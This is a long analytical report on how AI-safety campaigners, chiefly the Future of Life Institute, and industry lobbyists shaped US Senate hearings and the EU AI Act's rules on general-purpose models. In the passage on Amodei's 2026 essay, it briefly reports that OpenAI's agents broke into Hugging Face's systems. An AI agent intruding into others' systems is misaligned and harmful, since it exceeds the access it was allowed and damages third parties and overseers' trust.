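Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must stay ahead of China to protect American values. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications when they repeated the claims about benefits. In Leach's view, these beliefs made strict regulation look either impossible or unpatriotic, and they drew attention away from existing harms such as discrimination and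 energy use.

The study is useful as a description of what people said, but weaker as evidence that industry gave senators their ideas. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", with a similar one from Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia executive didn't testify until the third. Blumenthal likewise mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. The senators may have absorbed these ideas from the industry earlier, through lobbyists or the press, but an analysis of the hearings alone cannot show that. Leach also did the coding herself and doesn't report that a second reader checked it.

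Her claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry also needs some qualification. She counts ten of sixteen, but her own appendix lists 21 people, with eight classed as squarely in the tech industry and five others as having a past or partial tie to it. These five include William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google. Both appeared at a hearing for insiders, and nobody would assume they were speaking for their former employers.

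Leach's material also includes Blumenthal's response to FLI's main demand, a pause. Blumenthal chaired the second hearing, where Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified. He said there of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the competition among developers to a gold rush.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, thought committee hearings were too slow for AI, so he organised a series of forums instead, described in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). More than 60 senators came to the first session on 13 September 2023, the day of von der Leyen's speech. The guests included Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to *Private AI summit with senators, titans of tech garners controversy* (2023), 14 of the 22 guests were chief executives.

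Schumer kept the press and public out of the forum. Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren attacked the secrecy, and the Republican Marsha Blackburn said Congress had always done its business "in the sunshine". Schumer replied that he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum*.

The public therefore knows about the session mostly from the people who took part. Musk said afterwards that AI could harm "all humans everywhere" and called for a federal department of AI, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023). Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that Schumer told reporters he had asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI and that "every single person raised their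 hands".

The question was so broad that an executive could raise his hand whether he wanted strict licensing or a weak federal law that preempts state ones. Schumer also reported consensus on points including federal support for innovation and guardrails against bias, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) judged quick action unlikely, partly because a budget dispute was occupying Congress. The warnings had led over 60 senators to attend, but no comprehensive law followed.

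### From a pause to a ban

FLI's demands became stricter after 2023. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Failure to meet either condition could extend the ban indefinitely. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, and FLI's page later showed 134,015, more than four times the total for the pause letter.

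Some European politicians were receptive. In February 2026 Russell and Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy, spoke to members of the European Parliament at a meeting in Brussels. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, also took part. Its account, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont as saying that political momentum was building towards a moratorium. Brando Benifei, who had signed the members' reply to the pause letter three years earlier, called loss of control a real threat.

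PauseAI had an incentive to pick the most encouraging quotations, and what people say at a meeting does not commit them to vote a certain way. Bricmont also said that "the wake-up call is coming from CEOs themselves", which suggests that company executives had done as much as any campaign to persuade her. The EU's amendments to the AI Act that July imposed no moratorium. The White House openly opposed the kind of international agreement that a ban would need. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said at a summit in India that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

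In March 2026 FLI sought broader support. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a declaration of 34 principles whose signatories included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several faith groups. They asked for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told AFP that superintelligence could replace every human job. That argument gives trade unions an immediate reason to sign even if they don't believe AI could cause extinction.

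That month FLI also launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The budget was more than FLI spent on marketing and communications in all of 2025. FLI said it chose these states because people there were already feeling AI's economic impact. All five were also due to elect a US senator that November, although FLI, as a charity, cannot legally support or oppose candidates.

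The coalition probably makes it harder for a politician to dismiss FLI as a group of worried technologists. But White House officials and prominent figures in Silicon Valley kept accusing it of "doomerism" that would help China, and FLI's former benefactor Vitalik Buterin objected to the campaigning itself. The effect of the advertising is even harder to assess, because if voters in Michigan became more worried about AI in 2026, the cause could have been the advertisements, news coverage or layoffs at a nearby employer. Separating these causes would require comparing Michigan with similar states where FLI didn't advertise.

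AI company employees also published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. In September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. By the end of September, six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls and outside auditors. The timing and the overlap in content suggest that the essay may have had some influence. However, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, which gave officials a separate reason to act. Amodei also runs a company with a commercial stake in how fast its competitors are allowed to move.

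### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many people who study discrimination, surveillance or working conditions argue that campaigns like these do damage because talk of extinction diverts the limited attention of officials and the public from harms already under way. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this case in *Scientific American* in 2023, and an editorial in *Nature* that year urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Bender's research on the dangers of large language models is among the references in FLI's pause letter, whose signatories also warned of propaganda and lost jobs.

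AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, sets out the objection in more detail in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp. They criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives a result larger than any harm to people alive now, so concerns such as human rights can never compete. They add that the probabilities are personal judgements and look more precise than they are. Companies also benefit, in their view, because the risk of extinction doesn't threaten current business models. A company can pay for research on a distant catastrophe and present itself as responsible while avoiding accountability for what its products do now.

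They are right that multiplying by trillions of future people can make any other concern disappear, but one can worry about extinction without that step. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI. A 5% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Russell, speaking in Brussels about superintelligence, attributed a much higher estimate, 10 to 50%, to most experts. An official can doubt the 5%, since it is a guess about something that has never happened, but the dispute is then about the size of a risk to the present population and has little to do with longtermism.

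Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction also often leave their causal claims unproven. They argue that the warnings increase hype and investment in AI, and so divert attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money reduced attention to present harms.

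Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

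Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant. The researchers adjusted the p-values because running many tests can produce significant results by chance.

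| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
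| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only statistically significant one. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, is what the distraction hypothesis predicts, but it narrowly misses significance and did not recur in the third, larger experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

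Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They don't settle what happens in a government, because the survey covered the public and not legislators. A participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a committee has to divide its time between them. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for exposure to years of campaigning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people misjudge AI, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention.

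Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That figure would show distraction from present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on them. A donor worried mainly about extinction might have spent it on pandemics instead.

Officials' agendas so far give the objection little support. Two of the six Senate hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, and Blumenthal's opening remarks in the first were mostly about harms that had already happened. When Leach found senators neglecting present harms, she blamed their faith in AI's benefits more than any fear of extinction. After the sentence about extinction, von der Leyen urged the adoption of a law that mostly regulates ordinary uses of AI. Campaigners have also moved closer to their critics. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a longtime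 critic of large technology companies, endorsed FLI's 2026 declaration.

The critics have a stronger case about who gets invited. Seats at a hearing or a closed forum are scarce, and Blumenthal told Altman that his warnings were the reason the senators wanted him there. If warning of catastrophe helps executives get invited, people who have documented wrongful arrests or biased hiring software may be left out, even when the senators intend to discuss those problems. But the heads of the largest AI companies would probably have been invited even if they had never mentioned extinction.

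## How general-purpose AI entered the EU AI Act

The AI Act's treatment of general-purpose AI changed at least five times between April 2021 and December 2023, and several lobbies had put their requests in writing. The Act therefore allows a closer test of influence than speeches and invitations do.

### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and classed others as "high-risk", including AI for hiring, education, migration control and critical infrastructure. Anyone selling a high-risk system would first have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

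This scheme did not provide for general-purpose AI. A company can use a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to write jokes or to rank job applicants. Under the proposal, a start-up that sold a program for ranking applicants with GPT-3 would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. OpenAI would have no such duties, even if the bias in the rankings came from the model and only OpenAI could correct it. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compare the later attempts to include these models with fitting a square peg into a round hole.

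The Commission seems to have left general-purpose AI out of its draft of the Act on purpose. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on minutes of Council meetings obtained through freedom-of-information requests. According to the minutes, the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

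Most of the later lobbying was about whether the duties should fall on a model's developer or on the companies that build products with the model. This also mattered to national governments, because the largest developers were mostly American and many of the companies that would build on their models were European.

### FLI's team in Brussels

FLI began working in Brussels in May 2021, a few weeks after the proposal appeared. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, led the work, and Risto Uuk did policy research. They were still FLI's only EU staff in January 2022, when they answered questions on an online forum. They said in *AMA* that they had chosen the AI Act because it was the first AI law from any major regulator and could influence the others. They had been in contact with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries.

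They also pointed out that France held the Council presidency, with Czechia and Sweden next. The government holding the six-month presidency chairs most Council meetings and writes the Council's compromise drafts, so a team of two can save a lot of effort by concentrating on it.

Most of the team's visible work was in writing. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), published that August, asked legislators to account for AI's future risks as well as its present ones, and used GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence as an example. Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, covered general-purpose systems first, and FLI published a separate paper on them in May. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) quotes the May paper's main request, which was to cover general-purpose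 AI by default and make sure responsibility was "not just on EU companies, but shared with the creators". Officials with no interest in extinction risk could support that request on economic grounds.

FLI also looked for allies among groups that worry about present harms. It backed a statement, largely about discrimination and fairness, by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups. In June 2022 Uuk wrote an opinion article with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and a civil-society letter on general-purpose AI followed in October.

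The team's most widely read product was probably its website on the Act, which carries the text of the law, analysis and a tool that helps companies check whether the law applies to them. Future of Life Institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* presents the site as a source of up-to-date information, separate from FLI's position papers. FLI also sends out a newsletter every two weeks. On the sign-up page, Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021), FLI calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers" and claims more than 40,000 subscribers, a figure that dates from long after the negotiations. The website made FLI's name familiar to the officials and lobbyists who had to follow the file, though a reference site doesn't win arguments about individual clauses.

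### The Council's drafts

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, produced the first draft of the Act to mention general-purpose AI. Its November compromise text added an article that mostly protected developers. Offering a general-purpose system would not by itself create any duties under the Act, which would fall instead on whoever gave the system a regulated purpose. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the article still failed to address the harms arising from these systems.

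France reversed this in May 2022. Its draft required developers of general-purpose systems to carry out conformity assessments, but let them check their own compliance and set lighter requirements than those for high-risk systems. According to the minutes of a meeting on 17 May, some governments welcomed the change and others said that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission, which had seen no need for a definition, now supported one.

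Google had already begun to object in April, when its vice-president Marian Croak argued at a conference Google sponsored that general-purpose models should not have to follow the rules for high-risk systems. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, and the shadow rapporteur Axel Voss also took part. Google told the Commission privately that the French draft "completely shifts the burden" to developers, and wrote in July that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency, which followed France's, that the Act could do without a separate section for general-purpose AI.

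BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft helped to create, took the same side. In a letter of September 2022, it urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI, arguing that they would affect AI development in Europe and hamper innovation. It also said that developers "large and small" would face significant requirements, some of them technically insurmountable. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of his members to sign the letter. He advised them not to, because small companies would have to meet the requirements themselves if the developers did not. Allied for Startups, another association, signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta, although it says that they have no vote on its positions.

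The US government also objected that month in a "non-paper", an unofficial statement of its views. It told the Czech presidency that putting risk-management duties on all providers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". Google had written something similar in July, which suggests that the government and the company were using the same arguments, although it doesn't show that one had copied the other.

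The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Under it, some requirements for high-risk AI would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had studied the matter and decided which ones in a separate legal act, at least a year and a half later. A developer could also avoid these requirements by ruling out high-risk uses of its system, as the Commission explained to Google in a meeting.

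Schyns considers the delay a victory for the industry. It was one compared with the French draft, but developers were worse off than under the Commission's proposal or the Slovenian draft, since Microsoft had asked for no section on general-purpose AI and the Council had adopted one.

According to a summary by NEWS.am, POLITICO reported in November 2022, shortly before the Council's vote, that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft had lost their arguments with FLI. FLI had three people in Brussels at the time. Kai Zenner, who advised Voss on the Act, called them "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise and raised many good points, though he found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

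Zenner's opinion carries some weight because Voss was sceptical of strict rules for general-purpose AI. But Zenner judged only the team's quality and didn't name a clause that FLI had changed. POLITICO's most specific example came from another part of the Act, the ban on manipulative AI. FLI wanted to extend it beyond "subliminal" methods, and Parliament's other rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache, was pushing to make it more comprehensive.

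### OpenAI's paper and Parliament's position

Members of the European Parliament submitted thousands of amendments by a June 2022 deadline, several months before ChatGPT was released. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any AI system without a determined use as high-risk. The centre-right European People's Party proposed a limited conformity assessment for general-purpose AI. The liberal Renew group would have required developers of general-purpose AI to meet only accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements. The conservative ECR group proposed a clause that repeated the Slovenian draft and required nothing of these developers.

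OpenAI first met Commission officials in Brussels that month. According to the Commission's record, OpenAI's staff were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published the seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that people could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways. It described its safety measures and asked the officials to remove an amendment that would have made AI high-risk if it generated text or images a person could mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for modest uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job advertisement.

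The amendment was still under discussion in March 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache proposed a high-risk classification for systems, such as ChatGPT, that write complex texts without human oversight. Voss objected that this would cover "numerous activities" that carried no risk. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of the period, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four. Over the year to mid-October, two-thirds of the 277 recorded meetings were with companies and trade associations, and about a tenth with civil society.

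Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 dropped the idea. It introduced a separate category of "foundation models", which would not be high-risk automatically. The term and most of the definition came from a Stanford University paper. A new Article 28b would require developers of these models to show that they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

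Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." That is true of the high-risk amendment, and the text also gained an exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions. The evidence that OpenAI's paper caused these changes is weaker. OpenAI had sent it to the Commission and the Council, but it was Parliament that dropped the amendment, nine months later and with part of its own centre-right opposed. OpenAI did meet members of Parliament directly in 2023, but members don't have to disclose what lobbyists tell them. Parliament also gave foundation models duties that were not in the Commission's proposal, so OpenAI did not escape regulation. A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI supported the new category, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in May that the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply. He then said it had no plans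 to leave.

### What FLI and the large companies asked for in the trilogue

In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out FLI's amendments for the trilogue in the form negotiators use, with suggested wording for articles and recitals and a justification for each. They supported Parliament's Article 28b but wanted it to apply to all general-purpose AI. They argued that treating foundation models separately would create a loophole. Anthropic's Claude, for example, might not count as a foundation model because customers could get it only as a finished product at the time. Other developers, they argued, could likewise avoid the extra duties by temporarily barring European companies from building on their systems.

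FLI also drafted a fifth paragraph for Article 28b that would require "know your customer" checks, like those at banks. A developer would have to ask its business customers what they planned to do with the model, check periodically that they were doing it, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a danger. According to the paper, OpenAI favoured such checks and Microsoft had proposed a version for sensitive areas. FLI also wanted an outside body to assess general-purpose systems, an end to the exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses, and a new EU agency for AI.

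The paper's case rested on discrimination, disinformation, elections and the risk that AI would make chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaper to develop. Most of these concerns were already familiar in Brussels. Only a few passages reflected FLI's longer-term worries, such as a request that the law cover systems that can plan over long periods.

The large companies' papers were at least as detailed. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of them from the Swedish government. Meta sent member states a 134-page document in the negotiators' four-column format, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column for the compromise. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from Article 28b and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google wrote in September that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Google,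 Microsoft and Meta all opposed the disclosure of copyrighted training data.

In October the negotiators considered a top tier of "very capable foundation models", whose developers would face regular checks by independent auditors. The press reported this on 17 October, but Microsoft had already sent governments a revised paper, dated 13 October, asking that the Act cover only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the closed talks, which is the best explanation for the timing. A small group like FLI would find that advantage hard to match. The industry was not united, though, as Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier altogether.

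### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

Europe's own AI companies had far fewer lobbyists, but their governments listened to them. Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023, raised €105 million within about a month. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022, was one of its founding advisers. He wrote that the rules for foundation models would in practice prevent Europe from developing its own large language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a widening productivity gap with the United States.

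Mistral argued, as Google and Microsoft did, that the law should regulate applications and not the underlying models. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of its main investors. These ties blur the distinction between European and American industry. But Mistral also had its own reason to resist the rules, since compliance costs would burden a company of about 18 people more than they would burden Google.

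Germany had a similar hope in Aleph Alpha, a start-up that had announced funding of $500 million. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, told officials and companies from France, Germany and Italy that Europe's competitiveness depended on its ability to develop AI. In November the three governments opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over this position. They had reason to fear that the whole law would fail, because European elections were due in June 2024 and any delay could push the law into the next parliament.

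Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings during this dispute and concluded that the large companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the rules that foundation models needed. That conclusion looks premature given the deal negotiators reached a few weeks later.

### Articles 51 to 55

The final Act replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and gave them a chapter separate from the rules on high-risk uses. Article 53 requires all developers of these models to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

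Article 51 classifies a model as posing a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission and lets the developer argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

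A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the number of these operations needed to train the usual kind of language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it trains on). The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change.

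Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. Training it on twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about a month to perform 10^25 operations.

This threshold is practical because developers know roughly how much computation training will take before it starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's dangers until it exists. But computation measures capability only indirectly, and more efficient methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. The law scholar Ho Chih-hsing, quoted in TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*, asks what justifies putting GPT-4 above the threshold and GPT-3.5 below it.

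The table compares the final law with the main requests.

| Proposed rule | Supported by | Opposed by | In the final law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for developers of general-purpose models | FLI, AI ethics researchers | Google and Microsoft (in 2022), Mistral | Yes |
| High-risk status for general-purpose AI by default | AI ethics researchers | Google, OpenAI | No |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Google, Microsoft (in 2023) | FLI | Partly: all have some duties, the most capable have more |
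| Assessment by outside experts | FLI, Parliament | Microsoft | No |
| Disclosure about copyrighted training data | Parliament | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Yes, as part of a summary of all training content |

The Act also omits FLI's "know your customer" checks, and the AI Office is part of the Commission instead of the separate agency FLI had wanted. Microsoft got its exemption for models not on the market, at least for those used only in research, development and prototyping. Such an exemption was always likely, because the Act as a whole regulates products on the market.

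The Act's definition is close to what FLI wanted, but FLI may not have influenced it. Gstrein and colleagues note that FLI had asked the negotiators to treat foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI, and the final text has no separate category for either. FLI's draft described systems that can serve "a wide range of distinct and downstream tasks" regardless of how they reach the market. The Act's definition refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks" and likewise applies however a developer brings the model to market. But Brakel and Uuk explained in the paper that they had combined the Council's and Parliament's texts to write their definition, so negotiators working from the same two texts could have arrived at this wording without reading FLI's.

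### ChatGPT's part in the outcome

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the team that drafted the Commission's proposal, said that "without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose AI models (GPAI) would never have existed", according to TVBS News. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post on Silicon Continent, a blog critical of the Act, summarises a fuller account he gave to the newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025. In that account, ChatGPT appeared about a week before the Council settled its position. It created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios", to which FLI's pause letter and von der Leyen's speech on extinction added. Mazzini argued that politicians should have started a separate law, but with their mandates running out in 2024, they attached a new section to a nearly finished one.

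The release of ChatGPT cannot explain why legislators took up general-purpose AI. The subject had been in the Council's text for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and all the large political groups in Parliament that had tabled amendments on it had done so by June 2022. ChatGPT explains the form of the rules much better. The Council's position applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details for later, whereas the final Act has separate duties for models. In slides for a talk in Zurich, Mazzini (2025) lists the regulation of foundation models as a feature of Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, and not of the Council's.

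Mazzini knows the legislation better than almost anyone, but he is also a party to the dispute. His team had left general-purpose AI out of the proposal. He no longer works at the Commission and wants the EU to stop the Act or change it substantially, so he has some reason to present the added chapter as a product of panic. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, Parliament and the Council would still have had to reconcile their clauses on general-purpose AI, and would probably have told the Commission to write rules later, as the Council wanted.

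### How much was FLI's doing

FLI's strongest claim to influence concerns the period before ChatGPT, when few people outside Brussels cared about the subject. FLI was in contact with the French government by January 2022 and made general-purpose systems its first recommendation in March. In May, France proposed duties for developers of these systems. FLI may have persuaded the French, or French officials may have noticed the gap themselves; no published email or minute shows which. FLI was not the only source of the idea. ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, had published a paper warning that leaving general-purpose AI out could stifle innovation. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites that paper in support.

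FLI did best where others wanted the same thing and failed with demands that were more its own, like the customer checks. This suggests that it strengthened a broader coalition but could not win a clause by itself. Still, its team of two or three people kept raising an obscure issue with the right officials for a year, and may have made more difference than its size would suggest, particularly against opponents who wanted no clause at all.

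The rules on systemic risk may owe something to FLI's public campaign. TVBS News, drawing on its interview with Mazzini, reports that the pause letter and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 reflected a public anxiety that prompted the EU to add the concept. The letter had singled out systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a threshold for the most powerful models follows similar reasoning. Yet in July 2023 FLI's lobbyists had supported the Council's approach of not dividing general-purpose AI into classes. The term "systemic risk" also had precedents, including the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, which placed extra duties on the largest platforms because of their "systemic risks".

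### The AI ethics researchers

Researchers who regard talk of extinction as a distraction also asked for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, led a brief on the subject, Kak and Myers West's *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU’s AI Act* (2023). More than 50 people and organisations supported it, and Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru were among the experts who led the effort. Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team until, by her account, the company fired her over a paper on the harms of large language models. According to the Mozilla Foundation, its head, Mark Surman, cited her when he argued for regulation without "being distracted by hype".

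The brief came too late to explain the Council's drafts or the rapporteurs' proposal of March 2023, although it may have strengthened Parliament's resolve before the June vote. The researchers' earlier work probably mattered more. Article 28b's list of risks emphasises fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, which is much closer to their concerns than to a fear of losing control of AI. FLI's own papers relied on studies of bias. In September 2023, AlgorithmWatch (2023) asked the negotiators for clear, technology-neutral definitions, a request similar to FLI's objection that Parliament's definition depended too much on current training methods.

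This overlap makes it hard to credit either group separately. Voting records don't show whether a member of Parliament supported Article 28b because of biased hiring software or because of rogue AI. The ethics researchers' more distinctive demand, high-risk status for general-purpose AI, also failed.

### Industrial policy on both sides

Governments' interest in their own companies explains why the rules were weakened in late 2023, and perhaps why they were introduced. In 2022, duties for developers would have fallen mainly on American companies and reduced the burden on European companies that used their models. The French presidency proposed such duties in May 2022, the month Cédric O left the government. Eighteen months later, France had its own developer in Mistral and opposed binding rules for foundation models.

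France may have changed its position less than it seems. A country that holds the presidency is supposed to seek a compromise among the member states, so the 2022 draft may not have reflected what France itself wanted. But the later French position closely fit Mistral's interests, as does the final law in some respects. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters. By the formula above, reaching 10^25 operations would have required training it on more than 200 trillion tokens, far more than any developer was then using. Mistral had also released it as open source, and Article 53 exempts such models from most documentation requirements.

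The three governments still failed to replace binding rules with the codes of conduct they had proposed. Parliament insisted on binding rules, and if the talks had collapsed, the governments would have lost a law they wanted for other reasons. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had to adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training data, and they could face the heavier duties if their models grew.

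## The EU code of practice and the delay of the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't list those risks or specify who should do the testing. Legislators left such details to a code of practice. Companies that sign the code can show that they obey the law by following the code, while those that refuse to sign must prove it in some other way.

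The companies that had fought the general-purpose clauses could now try to soften them through the code of practice. They had one advantage they had lacked with the Act itself, because the code was voluntary and they could refuse to sign it. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quotes a civil-society participant who said the code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed away, so its drafters would give them enough to get their signatures. This leverage was limited, because the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

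### How thirteen experts wrote the code

The AI Office chose 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs, partly for their independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and the other three covered systemic risk: how to assess it, what technical safeguards to use, and how companies should organise their oversight. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed FLI's pause letter, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on oversight.

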